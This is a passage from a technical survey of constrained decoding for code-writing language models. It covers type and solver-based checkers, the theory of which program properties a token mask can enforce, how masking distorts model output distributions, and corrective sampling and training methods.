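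In their example, a model is asked for a sum of odd numbers with an even total. Suppose it has written `1+2` so far. The 2 doesn't necessarily break the rule, because the model might still add a digit to make an odd number such as 21.

1. The framework splits the text in every possible way. The `2` is either a whole number or the start of a longer one, such as 21.
2. It builds the set of all sums that begin with `1+2`. The set is infinite, but its description is short because it refers to itself: a sum is a number, or a sum followed by `+` and a number.
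3. The first pruner removes every program that contains an even number. Nothing remains of the case in which the second number is exactly 2.
4. The second pruner removes every program with an odd total. `1+21` survives, since its total is 22.
5. The framework tests whether the remaining set is empty, using the same kind of repeated marking that finds phrases in a grammar that can never end.

The set isn't empty, so `1+2` is viable. If the model now proposes another `+`, the 2 becomes a finished number. The first pruner then empties the set, and the framework forbids the token.

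The pruners work piece by piece on the description of the infinite set, never going through its programs one at a time. When a pruner reaches a piece it has already handled, the framework adds a link back to the earlier result.

Nagy and colleagues used the framework to enforce type safety in a subset of TypeScript and equivalence to a reference program. Equivalence is useful when a model should rewrite code without changing what it does. To enforce it, the pruner keeps only programs that a list of rewriting rules can turn into the reference, such as the rule that *x* + *y* equals *y* + *x*. In both cases, the framework produced acceptable programs more often than the same models did with no constraint or with only a grammar.

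No checker can decide exactly which unfinished programs have a well-typed ending, as the next section discusses, so a designer has to choose which kind of error to allow. The prefix automaton search used by Mündler and colleagues can reject a prefix that has a valid ending. ChopChop's type pruner never does this, but it can accept a prefix that has no valid ending. The final program is still safe because ChopChop checks the complete program before returning it, but the model may waste tokens continuing a prefix that can't lead to a valid program.

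### Asking a solver about half-written C

Types don't catch the division by zero in `average`, because `sum / n` has the right type whether or not `n` is 0. The checker has to reason about the values that variables can have when the program runs. Maghera and colleagues argue that ChopChop's descriptions are a poor fit for this. A loop counter has a new value on each pass, and the description would need a separate symbol for every value. Their own system, AGDecode, hands the question to an SMT solver, a program that decides automatically whether a logical formula about numbers and similar data can be true. This is their example of an unfinished C function:

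```c
void foo(int num) { int *x = malloc(sizeof(int)); *x = 16 / num;
```

The function `malloc` reserves memory and returns its address, or the null address if there is no memory left. The code writes to `*x` without checking that `x` isn't null, and it divides by `num` without checking that `num` isn't 0. Later lines can't repair either fault, because the faulty line will already have run.

AGDecode attaches information to each phrase of the grammar, such as the values of the variables and the conditions under which the program reaches that point. It leaves a hole for each part that the model hasn't written yet. It then translates the phrases into Horn clauses, which are if-then statements with any number of conditions and one conclusion. The clause for division amounts to this:

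> If *e*₁ has the value *v*₁, *e*₂ has the value *v*₂, and *v*₂ ≠ 0, then *e*₁ / *e*₂ is valid and has the value *v*₁ ÷ *v*₂.

The solver checks whether the holes can be filled so that *every* run of the program avoids an error. The code above can't be completed this way, because a caller could pass 0 for `num` whatever code comes next. If the model had first written `if (num == 0) return;`, no run with a zero could reach the division, and the solver could accept the division, though the pointer would still need its own check.

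Solvers can return "unknown" or run out of time, and Maghera and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this. The first, used in their proofs, is to assume an ideal solver that always answers. In conservative mode, the system treats "unknown" as a no, which is safe but rules out some valid programs. In speculative mode, the system treats "unknown" as a yes and relies on a later check of the longer text to catch any fault.

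The paper says that AGDecode is sound and complete if the solver is ideal, but its two main theorems about prefixes don't establish both. The "soundness" theorem states that if the solver rejects a prefix, no valid program begins with it. The "completeness" theorem states that if a valid program begins with a prefix, the solver accepts it. If the solver always answers, the two theorems are equivalent, and both mean that the system never forbids a viable prefix, which this report calls completeness. Neither theorem shows that an accepted prefix can be finished safely. For prefixes, that guarantee comes from the definition of an ideal solver. For finished programs, soundness comes from a separate theorem, which states that the clauses have a solution exactly when the program obeys the rules.

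Maghera and colleagues converted the 161 C++ HumanEval problems to C and kept the 77 that deal with memory and pointers and don't use fractional numbers. CodeLlama 13B, instructed to check every pointer before using it, wrote the programs at three temperatures. The system ran in speculative mode with a limit of 5 seconds per query, and checked for use of a null pointer, division by zero, and reading a variable that has no value yet.

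| | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the solver | 3,911 | 3,602 | 4,291 |
| Rejected | 46.1% | 43.9% | 38.9% |
| Accepted | 30.6% | 30.8% | 39.4% |
| Timed out | 23.3% | 25.4% | 21.7% |
| Median time to reject | 0.001 s | 0.002 s | 0.001 s |
| Median time to accept | 1.8 s | 2.0 s | 1.1 s |

The solver rejects bad tokens quickly but is slow to accept good ones. At these speeds, a program with 200 accepted tokens would take several minutes, whereas a good grammar engine needs a tiny fraction of a second for the same number. Maghera and colleagues themselves call the approach mostly infeasible at the level of single tokens.

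The results provide little evidence about safety. The paper doesn't report how many of the 77 programs were finished, how many contained one of the three faults, or how many would have contained one without AGDecode. The main evidence that the constraint works is a single example, in which the model wrote `assert(arr)` at the top of a sorting function and later wrote `arr[`. The system accepted the bracket, but rejected it when Maghera and colleagues deleted the `assert` line.

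They also found that the system recovers from some unsafe constructs more easily than others. If it rejects the bracket in `arr[0]`, the model can still turn `arr` into a check such as `arr == NULL`. If it rejects the name in `*arr`, the remaining `*` must be followed by a pointer that is safe to dereference, and there usually isn't one. The prototype can't go back and delete the `*`, so without a safe pointer it can't finish the program. For the same reason, it can't withdraw a token that it accepted after a timeout and later found to be bad.

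AGDecode has no memory model, meaning it doesn't track what memory contains or how large each block is. In `average`, it should block `sum / n` until the language model rules out `n == 0`. But none of its three rules covers the loop with `i <= n` or the overflow in `sum`.

### Checking after each complete piece

The slow queries in AGDecode tended to come in the middle of an expression. After `arr[i`, the solver has to consider every expression that begins with `i`. Once the statement is complete, it has only one expression to consider, so the query is easy. Maghera and colleagues conclude that checking at the end of each statement is more practical, provided the system can back up when a check fails.

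*Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation* (Chen, Babikian and Hernández López, 2026) presents MeMoDecode, a system for small special-purpose languages that describe things like flowcharts, taxonomies and database queries, not for general programs. A grammar mask restricts each token. Whenever the model completes a unit, such as one box or arrow of a flowchart, the system adds it to a diagram of what the text describes so far. A solver called Refinery then tests whether the diagram can still be completed in a way that obeys all the rules. If it can't, the system returns to the last good point and samples again.

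One of the languages comes from CLEVR, a set of questions about pictures of simple objects. To answer "What color is the cube?", a program takes all objects in the scene, keeps the cubes, checks that there is exactly one, and looks up its color. A program that skips the check is grammatical, but it passes a set of objects to the color lookup, which needs a single object. This requirement is one of 17 such rules for CLEVR.

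Chen and colleagues tested six open-weight models. The table gives the share of outputs by the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, that obeyed both the grammar and all the other rules, with GPT-5.5 for comparison.

| Language | Llama, no constraint | Llama, grammar mask | Llama, MeMoDecode | GPT-5.5, no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomies | 82.3% | 82.0% | 91.3% | 98.7% |
| Flowcharts | 96.2% | 97.2% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
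| Block-world queries | 76.9% | 94.9% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
| CLEVR | 64.8% | 58.2% | 77.0% | 82.9% |

On CLEVR, the grammar mask alone gave worse results than no constraints, and MeMoDecode gave better results than either. The same was true of the share of programs that gave the right answer, which was 58.0% without constraints, 52.0% with the grammar mask alone and 65.7% with MeMoDecode. A stronger model without constraints still did better on three of the four languages.

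MeMoDecode falls short of 100% partly because after 50 retries it continues with only the grammar mask. It also rejects only faults that no continuation can fix, so a model can end the text with a fixable fault still in place.

Chen and colleagues proved that MeMoDecode never scores below a grammar mask with the same random seed, as long as an output that breaks the rules scores zero. If the grammar mask leads to a valid output, the solver has nothing to reject and the two outputs are identical. If the mask leads to an invalid output, it scores zero, so MeMoDecode can't score lower. In 20,250 comparisons, MeMoDecode won 715, tied 19,534 and lost one. It lost that one because the model wrote an enormous number as an identifier, which caused an integer overflow in the solver and made it reject a valid program.

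The checks took little time, and most of the extra time went to regenerating rejected units. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average time per taxonomy rose from about 11.2 to 11.8 seconds. On CLEVR, where retries were common, it nearly doubled, and for the smallest model it rose about sevenfold.

Chen and colleagues also compared retrying during generation, using MeMoDecode, with checking afterwards. They gave Qwen3-8B the same total number of tokens for each method. For checking afterwards, the model wrote complete outputs under a grammar mask until the tokens ran out, and a verifier then picked a valid one if there was any. MeMoDecode produced a valid output for about 93% of taxonomy requests, compared with about 88% for checking afterwards. MeMoDecode was slightly ahead on flowcharts and block-world queries, and the two were about equal on CLEVR. Early checking therefore saved some tokens, but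 for these short texts, writing several versions and keeping a valid one worked nearly as well.

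## Which properties an unfinished program can be tested for

A mask can block an error only at the token that makes it irreparable, meaning that no later text could make the program obey the rule. Before that token, the prefix is viable and an exact checker has to allow it. Some errors are irreparable as soon as the model writes them, but the model can still fix others almost on the last line.

### Errors that later text can repair

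Suppose `average` must never divide by zero, whatever the caller passes. Once the model has written `return sum / n`, no later line can fix the error, as with `16 / num` in AGDecode's example. An exact mask would forbid ` n` after `return sum /`. The model could still write `return sum / (n ? n : 1)`, which divides by 1 when `n` is 0.

Now take the contract for `average` as the rule. The model has declared `sum` as a `long long`, so overflow isn't a problem, but it starts the loop at 1:

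```c
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
        sum += a[i];
```

The loop skips the first element. But the next line can be `sum += a[0];`, which makes the total right again, so an exact mask can't forbid anything in the loop. Other faults in `average` divide in the same way:

| Text so far | Fault | Reparable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `i < idx;` | `idx` is undeclared | no | C requires the declaration to come first |
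| `int sum = 0;` | too small for some totals | yes | later code can use a `long long` instead |
| `for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++)` | one pass too many | yes | the body can begin with `if (i < n)` |
| the same loop, then `sum += a[i];` | reads `a[n]` | no | the loop is now complete |
| `return a[0];` | wrong result | no | nothing after it will run |

Most wrong results can be repaired until late in the function. Between any two statements, the model can append a correct `average` with new variable names and ignore everything above it, as long as the code so far always finishes, does nothing illegal, hasn't returned and has left the array and `n` unchanged. The prefix is viable even if it computes the largest element. So a mask for functional correctness can reject the code only when it returns a wrong value, does something illegal, loops forever or destroys its input. In most wrong versions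 of `average`, that first happens at the final `return`.

Even there, the mask acts very late. If `sum` lacks `a[0]`, the text `return sum / n` is still viable, because the model could continue it to `return sum / n * 0 + (sum + a[0]) / n;`, which is correct. Viability requires only that a correct continuation exists, however unlikely it is. In `return sum / n;`, the mask would therefore forbid only the semicolon. By then the model has written nearly the whole function, so the mask saves little compared with verifying the finished program.

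### Languages with little room for repair

This argument relies on C letting a programmer add code that overrides earlier code. In a more restricted language, a mask for correct results can block a token before the program is finished. *Unrealizability Logic* (Kim, D'Antoni and Reps, 2022) gives a way to prove that a set of programs contains no correct one. In one of its examples, a program can set `y` only to `x`, `x + 1`, `x + 1 + 1` and so on, and the task is to set `y` to 10. No program can do it, because when `x` is 15 the result is at least 15. If the task were to set `y` to `x + 2`, a mask could forbid the third `+ 1`, since the language has no way to subtract it.

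In another example, a program may add 2 to `x` repeatedly or add 3 repeatedly, but can't mix the two. It starts from a multiple of 6 and has to reach a number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 6. Adding 2s always gives an even number and adding 3s always gives a multiple of 3. The target is neither, so every program fails. The proof for the 2s covers infinitely many programs in two steps. Adding 2 once keeps `x` even, and running two programs in sequence keeps `x` even if each of them does. If the task were to reach remainder 3, the statement `x := x + 2` would be irreparable at the start of the program, because the program could then only add 2s.

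Some of these restricted cases allow an exact mask. The checker that Nagy and colleagues built for equivalence under rewriting rules is sound and complete, but the user must already have a correct program to use as the reference. *Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (2020) deals with expressions in linear integer arithmetic, which allows adding and comparing integers but not multiplying two variables. For a finite list of example inputs, an algorithm can always decide whether a grammar contains an expression that gets every example right. If it contains none, no expression in the grammar is right on all inputs. But an expression that passes the examples may fail on other inputs, so a mask based on this method could still admit dead ends.

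### Safety and liveness

The distinction between reparable and irreparable errors is older than language models. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, used it to define safety and liveness for running programs. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and if the program stops, its last state repeats forever. Their definitions are:

- *P* is a **safety** property if every execution that violates *P* has a finite beginning *α* such that *αβ* violates *P* for every continuation *β*.
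- *P* is a **liveness** property if every finite beginning *α* has some continuation *β* such that *αβ* satisfies *P*.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a program is fully correct if it never stops with a wrong result (partial correctness, a safety property) and it does stop (termination, a liveness property).

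The viability test has the same form, but with tokens instead of states. A mask can prevent every violation of a rule while the model is writing if each program that breaks the rule has a beginning that no continuation can fix. If every beginning can be continued into a program that follows the rule, the mask blocks only the end token.

Knowing that a property is a safety property of executions isn't enough to decide whether a mask can enforce it, because the mask tests unfinished text rather than executions. Partial correctness is a safety property of executions, but almost every beginning of a wrong `average` function can still be continued into a correct one, so the mask can rarely reject the error early. A mask can sometimes detect a violation of termination, which is a liveness property of executions, because a function that begins with `while (1) {}` will never stop, whatever text follows.

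### Where program text differs from a running program

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it works by watching a program run and stopping it before a forbidden step. One of his examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule needs two states. It starts in one that allows both operations, and the first file read moves it to one that doesn't allow sending. But no such monitor can guarantee that a customer who has paid will get the service, because the seller's program may stop before providing it.

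Like this monitor, a constraint checker follows a sequence one step at a time. But a run can end at any moment, so Schneider requires every beginning of an acceptable run to be acceptable too. Program text doesn't need to meet this condition, because the decoding software can withhold the end token until the program is acceptable.

The order of the text can also differ from the order of execution. In a run, nothing that happens later can change an earlier step, but later text can change what earlier text does:

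```c
    for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++) {
        sum += a[i];
        if (i == n - 1) break;
    }
```

After the model writes `sum += a[i];`, the loop would read `a[n]` if nothing else were added to its body, but the `break` on the next line ends the loop first. The error becomes impossible to prevent only when the model closes the loop without such a line.

The most important difference is that a monitor follows one run of a program, while a constraint checker examines the program's text, which determines every run. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider proved in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006) that a check made before a program runs can enforce exactly the decidable policies, those for which some algorithm always gives the right answer in finite time. A monitor can also enforce some undecidable policies, because it can wait until a forbidden event is about to occur.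 To prevent division by zero, a monitor only has to check the divisor `n` just before the division, whereas a constraint checker has to work out in advance whether any call could make `n` zero.

If a monitor catches a violation only when the program runs, the program stops while someone is using it. Checking the program's text can also cover policies that compare several runs. For example, whether a program leaks a secret depends on whether its output would have been different with another secret, and a monitor can't determine that from a single run.

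### Why no checker can be exact

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, applies to any property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide such a property correctly for every program. The rule against division by zero is an example. Suppose `search` is a function defined earlier in the file that takes no input, and the model has written this much:

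```c
int average(int *a, int n) {
    search();
    return 1 / 0;
```

The function will divide by zero if `search` ever finishes, and no later text can prevent it. If `search` runs forever, the division never happens, so the prefix is viable. An exact checker would therefore have to determine whether any given `search` finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it for all programs.

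A real computer has finite memory, so an algorithm could in principle check all its states, but there are far too many to do this in practice. Even in theory, finite data doesn't always make a question decidable. *What's Decidable about Syntax-Guided Synthesis?* (2015) considers whether a grammar contains a program that meets a specification. With finite data, this is decidable for tree grammars, which build programs from whole subexpressions, but undecidable for context-free grammars in general. With unlimited integers, Kim and colleagues proved the question undecidable even for programs without loops.

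Nagy and colleagues point out that viability, meaning whether an unfinished program can be completed into one that satisfies a rule, can be undecidable even when the rule is decidable for every finished program. For example, type-checking a finished program in their subset of TypeScript is routine, but no checker for prefixes of such programs can be both sound and complete. It would have to determine whether the available functions and values can combine, in any of infinitely many ways, into an expression of the required type.

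Unless the designer restricts the language, as sLua's designers did, the checker must sometimes reject a viable prefix or accept one that cannot be completed correctly. It is easy to design a checker that rejects too much. For example, Hamlen and colleagues replace "the program eventually stops" with "the program stops within 100 steps". An algorithm can decide the stricter rule by trying every input the program could read in 100 steps, but it also rejects a good program that needs 101.

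The TypeScript checker built by Mündler and colleagues also rejects valid code in a more ordinary case. TypeScript lets a function call another function defined further down the file, so a model might write `return total(a) / a.length` and define `total` afterwards. Biagiola and colleagues show that the checker forbids such a name because its definition doesn't exist yet, which pushes the model toward text it would rarely write. A checker could instead allow any function name that a later definition might supply, but it would then also allow misspelled names and might not detect the mistake until the end of the program.

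A checker that accepts some prefixes with no valid completion must check the whole program before it allows the end token, as ChopChop does. A post-hoc verifier does the same job. Rice's theorem also limits this full check when the property concerns the program's behavior, so a sound check must reject some correct programs.

### A program together with its proof

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent a computer from checking a proof. In proof-carrying code, which Necula introduced in 1997, the supplier delivers a program with a proof that it is safe, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. The computer only has to confirm that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones, not discover for itself whether the program is safe. A computer can therefore decide whether a finished text is a program followed by a valid proof that the program meets its contract, but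 this doesn't guarantee that a mask could enforce that rule while the text is unfinished.

One way to prove that a program without input stops is to list every step of its run. A checker can replay the list, and a complete list exists exactly when the program stops. Suppose the model has written the program and the heading "Proof that it stops", but no steps yet. This unfinished text is viable exactly when the program stops, so an exact mask would have to solve the halting problem.

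A mask can still forbid a proof step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. But a partial proof with no errors may be impossible to finish, unlike partial text with no errors under a grammar. If a finished `average` skips `a[0]`, no valid proof of its postcondition exists, yet the model can keep writing valid steps until it reaches the token limit. A search through all possible continuations would eventually find a proof if one existed, but would otherwise never end.

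A post-hoc verifier also encounters undecidable questions. When it returns "unknown", a programmer or a model can add an intermediate step to the proof or supply a loop invariant (a statement that is true before the loop and after every pass through it), and the verifier can try again. In `average`, a suitable invariant is that `sum` equals the exact total of the first `i` elements. A constraint checker has to allow or forbid the token before generation can continue, so when its solver returns "unknown", it has to guess, as AGDecode does.

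Invariants are also harder to find while a loop is unfinished. An invariant for a finished loop has to hold for only one body. To prove that a prefix is a dead end, the logic of Kim and colleagues requires an invariant that holds for every body the model could still write. They show that a single invariant is always enough in theory, but the general way of constructing it is often too complicated to use in a proof. They recommend splitting the possible bodies into smaller sets and finding an invariant for each.

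## What masking does to the model's choices

Even a mask that blocks exactly the right tokens can change which programs the model tends to write. Removing a token spreads its probability over the remaining tokens at that step, whether or not they are likely to lead to a good program.

Suppose a program must begin with token A or token B, and the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. Without a mask, the model would go on to write a valid program 1% of the time after A and every time after B. Both tokens have at least one valid continuation, so both pass the viability test and the mask leaves their probabilities unchanged. The model therefore picks A 90% of the time, and the mask then forces it into one of the few valid programs that begin with A.

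If the same model writes 1,000 whole programs without a mask, about 900 begin with A and the other 100 begin with B. Of these, 9 of the A programs and all of the B programs are valid. Discarding the invalid ones leaves 109 programs, and 100 of them, or about 92%, begin with B, which is nearly the opposite of what masking produces under the same rule.

Rejection sampling is post-hoc checking with retries. It discards each invalid program and has the model write a new one. This keeps the valid programs in the proportions the model gave them, whereas redrawing only the rejected token, as some engines do, does not. However, rejection sampling can take many attempts. The example needs about nine per valid program, and a stricter rule can need far more. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model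 for test files for the SQLite database, and only 2 of 500 obeyed the required grammar.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, worked out what a token-by-token method would have to do to match rejection sampling. After the text *p*, it should choose token *t* with probability

*P*(*t*) · *c*(*pt*) / Σ *P*(*u*) · *c*(*pu*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *c*(*x*) is the chance that the model, writing freely from *x*, ends with a valid program. A mask replaces *c* with 1 for every viable prefix and 0 for every other. In the example, *c* is 0.01 after A and 1 after B, but the mask treats both as 1.

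Masking is harmless when *c* is about the same for every allowed token, because *c* then cancels out of the formula. A strong model writing a familiar language produces valid text nearly every time, so *c* is close to 1 almost everywhere and the mask distorts very little. The distortion is large when the model often breaks the rule, either because it doesn't know the language well or because the rule forbids code it normally writes.

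Park and colleagues asked the model Mixtral for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then added a grammar that allowed only `00000` and any five-digit string beginning with 1. Under the mask, the share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%, because whenever the model began with 0, the grammar allowed only more zeros.

### Getting closer to the model's own distribution

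Nobody can calculate *c* exactly for a real model, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. Several methods estimate *c* or avoid the need to calculate it.

Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, learns from earlier attempts. It starts as an ordinary mask, with *c* set to 1 for every viable prefix. After each program, it adds up how much probability the mask removed along the way and lowers its estimates of *c* to match. If the first attempt in the example begins with A and the mask removes 99% of the probability at the next token, ASAp lowers its estimate of *c* after A to 0.01, and the next attempt has only an 8% chance of beginning with A.

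Real programs have many more dead ends, and most come much later in the text. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that the number of bad sequences to discover can grow exponentially with length, so ASAp can be about as slow as rejection sampling. In Park and colleagues' tests with Mistral 7B, the distribution on some tasks had barely improved after 2,000 samples. The effect on correctness was mixed. On one string-handling task, ASAp gave 1,588 correct programs out of 2,000, compared with 12 for masking. On another, it gave 69, compared with 363 for masking.

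Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, write several drafts side by side and repeat three steps:

1. **Extend:** the model adds a token to each draft under the grammar mask.
2. **Reweight:** the software multiplies each draft's weight by the total probability the model had given to the allowed tokens.
3. **Resample:** if the weights have become very uneven, it drops light drafts and copies heavy ones.

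Of ten drafts in the example, about nine begin with A and have a weight of 0.01 each, while one begins with B and has a weight of 1. B therefore has 92% of the total weight, as it should. But there is a 35% chance that none of the ten begins with B, in which case reweighting can't produce a program that does.

Loula and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model turn questions into database queries, using ten drafts. Accuracy was 53.1% without constraints, 55.9% with a grammar mask and 59.7% with reweighting. Adding resampling and a check that each column belonged to the right table raised it to 62.0%. They describe the gains from reweighting as modest across their tasks, and suggest that masking may distort this kind of output less than ordinary prose. The extra checks rarely add more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but the model also has to write all ten drafts.

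Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead take one finished program and keep trying to replace it, a technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo. At each step, the software cuts the current program *w* at a random point, and the model rewrites the rest under the mask to give a new program *w′*. The software accepts the new program with probability

min(1, *P*(*w′*) · *q*(*w* | *w′*) / (*P*(*w*) · *q*(*w′* | *w*))).

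Here *P* is the probability the unmasked model gives to a program, and *q*(*w′* | *w*) is the chance that the procedure proposes *w′* when the current program is *w*. The ratio favors programs that are likely under the unmasked model but seldom produced by masked generation.

Suppose, in the example, that A and B each lead to only one valid program, and that the software always rewrites the program from the beginning. It accepts every proposal to replace the A program with the B program, but only 1 in 100 proposals to replace B with A. The chance of ending with B rises from 10% to 66% after ten steps, and approaches 92% with more steps.

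On small program-writing tasks, ten steps brought the output two to five times closer to the target than masking did in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also used the method to write inputs for fuzzing, which tests software on large numbers of varied inputs to expose bugs. Tests that started from their inputs reached 33.7% of the branches in SQLite's code, compared with 28.3% for inputs written under a plain mask. Fuzzing is a favorable case because variety matters a lot there, and someone who needs one correct `average` function has less reason to run ten rewrites.

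A faster approach is to learn the correction in advance. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, train a very small model for each grammar to estimate *c* from the parser's state and the candidate token. The corrected model's output was closer to the target than a plain mask's on 12 of 14 small grammars. It took 2.52 seconds per output on average, compared with 2.97 for the mask and 16.62 for ASAp. It was faster than the mask because fewer of its outputs had long, forced endings. Özgü and colleagues didn't measure whether more of the outputs solved the task, and matching the language model's probabilities more closely helps only if that model gives correct programs higher probability.

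### A checker that forbids good programs

All these corrections assume that the checker allows every valid program. If it doesn't, masking also prevents the model from writing some valid programs. Biagiola and colleagues measured how much this matters, using Mündler and colleagues' TypeScript checker and the same six models.

Each model generated ten programs for every HumanEval task at each of three temperatures, both with and without type constraints, for a total of about 57,000 programs. The weakest and strongest models did the same for MBPP, which added about 47,000. A program counted as a failure if it took more than 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens. The table gives the HumanEval results at the lowest temperature, 0.1.

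| Model | Passed tests, no constraints | Passed tests, type constraints | Ran out of tokens or time under constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4% | 50.5% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% | 6.0% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 3.5% |

The constraints lowered functional correctness for every model. Across both collections and all temperatures, the loss was statistically significant in 22 of 24 comparisons. The two exceptions were Gemma 2 2B and CodeLlama on HumanEval at temperature 1. The constraints didn't even reliably increase the share of programs that compiled, which fell from 98.1% to 90.9% for Qwen.

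Unfinished programs explain only part of this loss. For Qwen, they account for at most 3.5 of the 10 points lost, and checker crashes probably account for about 3 more. In much of the remainder, the checker must have caused the model to write a wrong program instead of a correct one.

One task was to count the even and odd palindromes up to *n*. Without constraints, Gemma 2 2B wrote a correct solution whose main loop calls a function named `isPalindrome`, which it defined further down the file. The checker forbids this kind of forward call. Under constraints, the model wrote `is`, but the checker ruled out the rest of the name, so the model completed it as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is "not a number". It then wrote a helper called `isN` that nothing calls. The program compiled but gave the wrong answer. In other cases, the same substitution caused the model to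 repeat itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

This gap in the checker matters because models often write such code. Biagiola and colleagues collected 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without constraints. The checker rejected 982 of them, or 23%.

They also compared the probability the model assigned to the programs it wrote with and without constraints. At temperature 0.1, the constrained programs were significantly less likely on about 22% of tasks and significantly more likely on only 2%. For Gemma 2 2B, the difference nearly vanished on tasks it solved correctly both ways. So the constraints lowered the probability mostly where the checker would have rejected the model's usual solution.

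The corrections described earlier might help here by making the model less likely to begin a line that the checker will block. But they were tested mainly with grammars, and they could never let the model write a program that the checker forbids.

### Why two studies of the same checker disagree

In tests by Mündler and colleagues, type constraints raised functional correctness, for example from 79.6% to 81.8% for Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval. Biagiola and colleagues, who also used a temperature of 1, found a drop from 81.5% to 74.7%.

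Different prompts or test sets can't explain much of this, because the two teams' scores *without* constraints differ by less than three points for each of the six models. The time limit can't explain much either, since it was 300 seconds in both studies. Biagiola and colleagues' token limit stopped only 1.1% of Qwen's constrained programs at this temperature.

The main reason is almost certainly that the two studies constrained different sets of programs. Mündler and colleagues constrained only programs that had failed to compile, to imitate a checker that covers all of TypeScript. This protected every good program that the actual checker would have rejected. Biagiola and colleagues applied the actual checker to every program from the first token.

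The first study therefore estimates what a complete checker might achieve, while the second measures what the existing one does, which makes the second more relevant to anyone choosing a tool today. The first team's procedure, as it stands, is still a sensible way to use an incomplete checker. A developer could let the model write freely, compile the result, and turn on the constraints only if it doesn't compile.

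### Training the model to suit the checker

Biagiola and colleagues describe the problem as one of alignment, meaning the overlap between the programs the model tends to write, those the checker accepts and those the language allows. If the checker is too hard to extend, one remedy is to change the model.

The experiments used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 32B. For each training task, the model wrote eight programs and received a reward of 1 for each program the checker accepted and 0 for each it rejected. The training tasks were those on which the checker had accepted fewer than 10% of the model's programs.

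| Model and test | No constraints, before → after | Type constraints, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 35.7% → 32.8% | 32.0% → 32.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 50.4% → 48.5% | 44.9% → 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 82.3% → 82.0% | 72.3% → 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 79.5% → 80.1% | 70.1% → 76.3% |

Both models learned to write code the checker accepts. On HumanEval, the share of their unconstrained programs that passed the checker rose from 72% to 92%, and far fewer constrained programs ran out of tokens or time. Qwen recovered about half of the performance it had lost to the constraints on HumanEval. Gemma's gap between constrained and unconstrained performance on HumanEval closed mainly because its unconstrained performance fell.

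The reward probably caused that decline. The program with `isNaN` passes the checker, so it would receive the full reward even though its answer is wrong. The training tasks came from the same two collections as the test, so the gains might be smaller on new tasks.

A reward can also reflect whether the output fits the request. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains a 1-billion-parameter model to work under its grammar, using a signal based partly on how well the original input could be reconstructed from the output. On two natural-language tasks, the trained model did better with a single output than methods that drew ten samples and reweighted or resampled them. On one of these tasks, full sequential Monte Carlo scored 0.236, while the untrained model scored 0.339 by taking the most likely allowed token each time. More sampling can apparently make the output worse if the scores guiding it are poor.

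In *Language Models Need Some Space*, Cesario (2026) also proposes making the training code less varied, or designing languages with fewer ways to write the same thing. A model trained only on code that defines helper functions before using them would seldom run into the gap that blocked `isPalindrome`.

### What happens when one space is forbidden

TypeScript is too complicated for a complete checker, so Biagiola and colleagues ran a further test with TOML, a simple configuration file format whose syntax a grammar can describe completely. This let them start with a complete checker and remove one feature at a time. The models wrote each of 100 documents ten times from written instructions. The table shows the share that matched the reference answer exactly.

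| Rule enforced | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No dotted keys, such as `a.b = 1` | 48.8% | 41.3% | 63.0% |
| No optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| No space before `=` | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model greatly, because about 40% of its documents were invalid without it. It helped Qwen2.5 much less. Of the 102 invalid documents it wrote without constraints, 66 had conflicting keys, an error the grammar can't detect. The 80-billion-parameter model made only two errors of any kind in 1,000 documents, not counting documents it didn't finish in time, so the grammar had almost nothing to correct.

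Forbidding the space before the equals sign cut the largest model's exact matches by 97%, even though `port= 80` and `port = 80` mean the same thing. The model hit the time or token limit on nearly all of its documents. Biagiola and colleagues conclude that spacing carries meaning for models even when it has no effect in the language.

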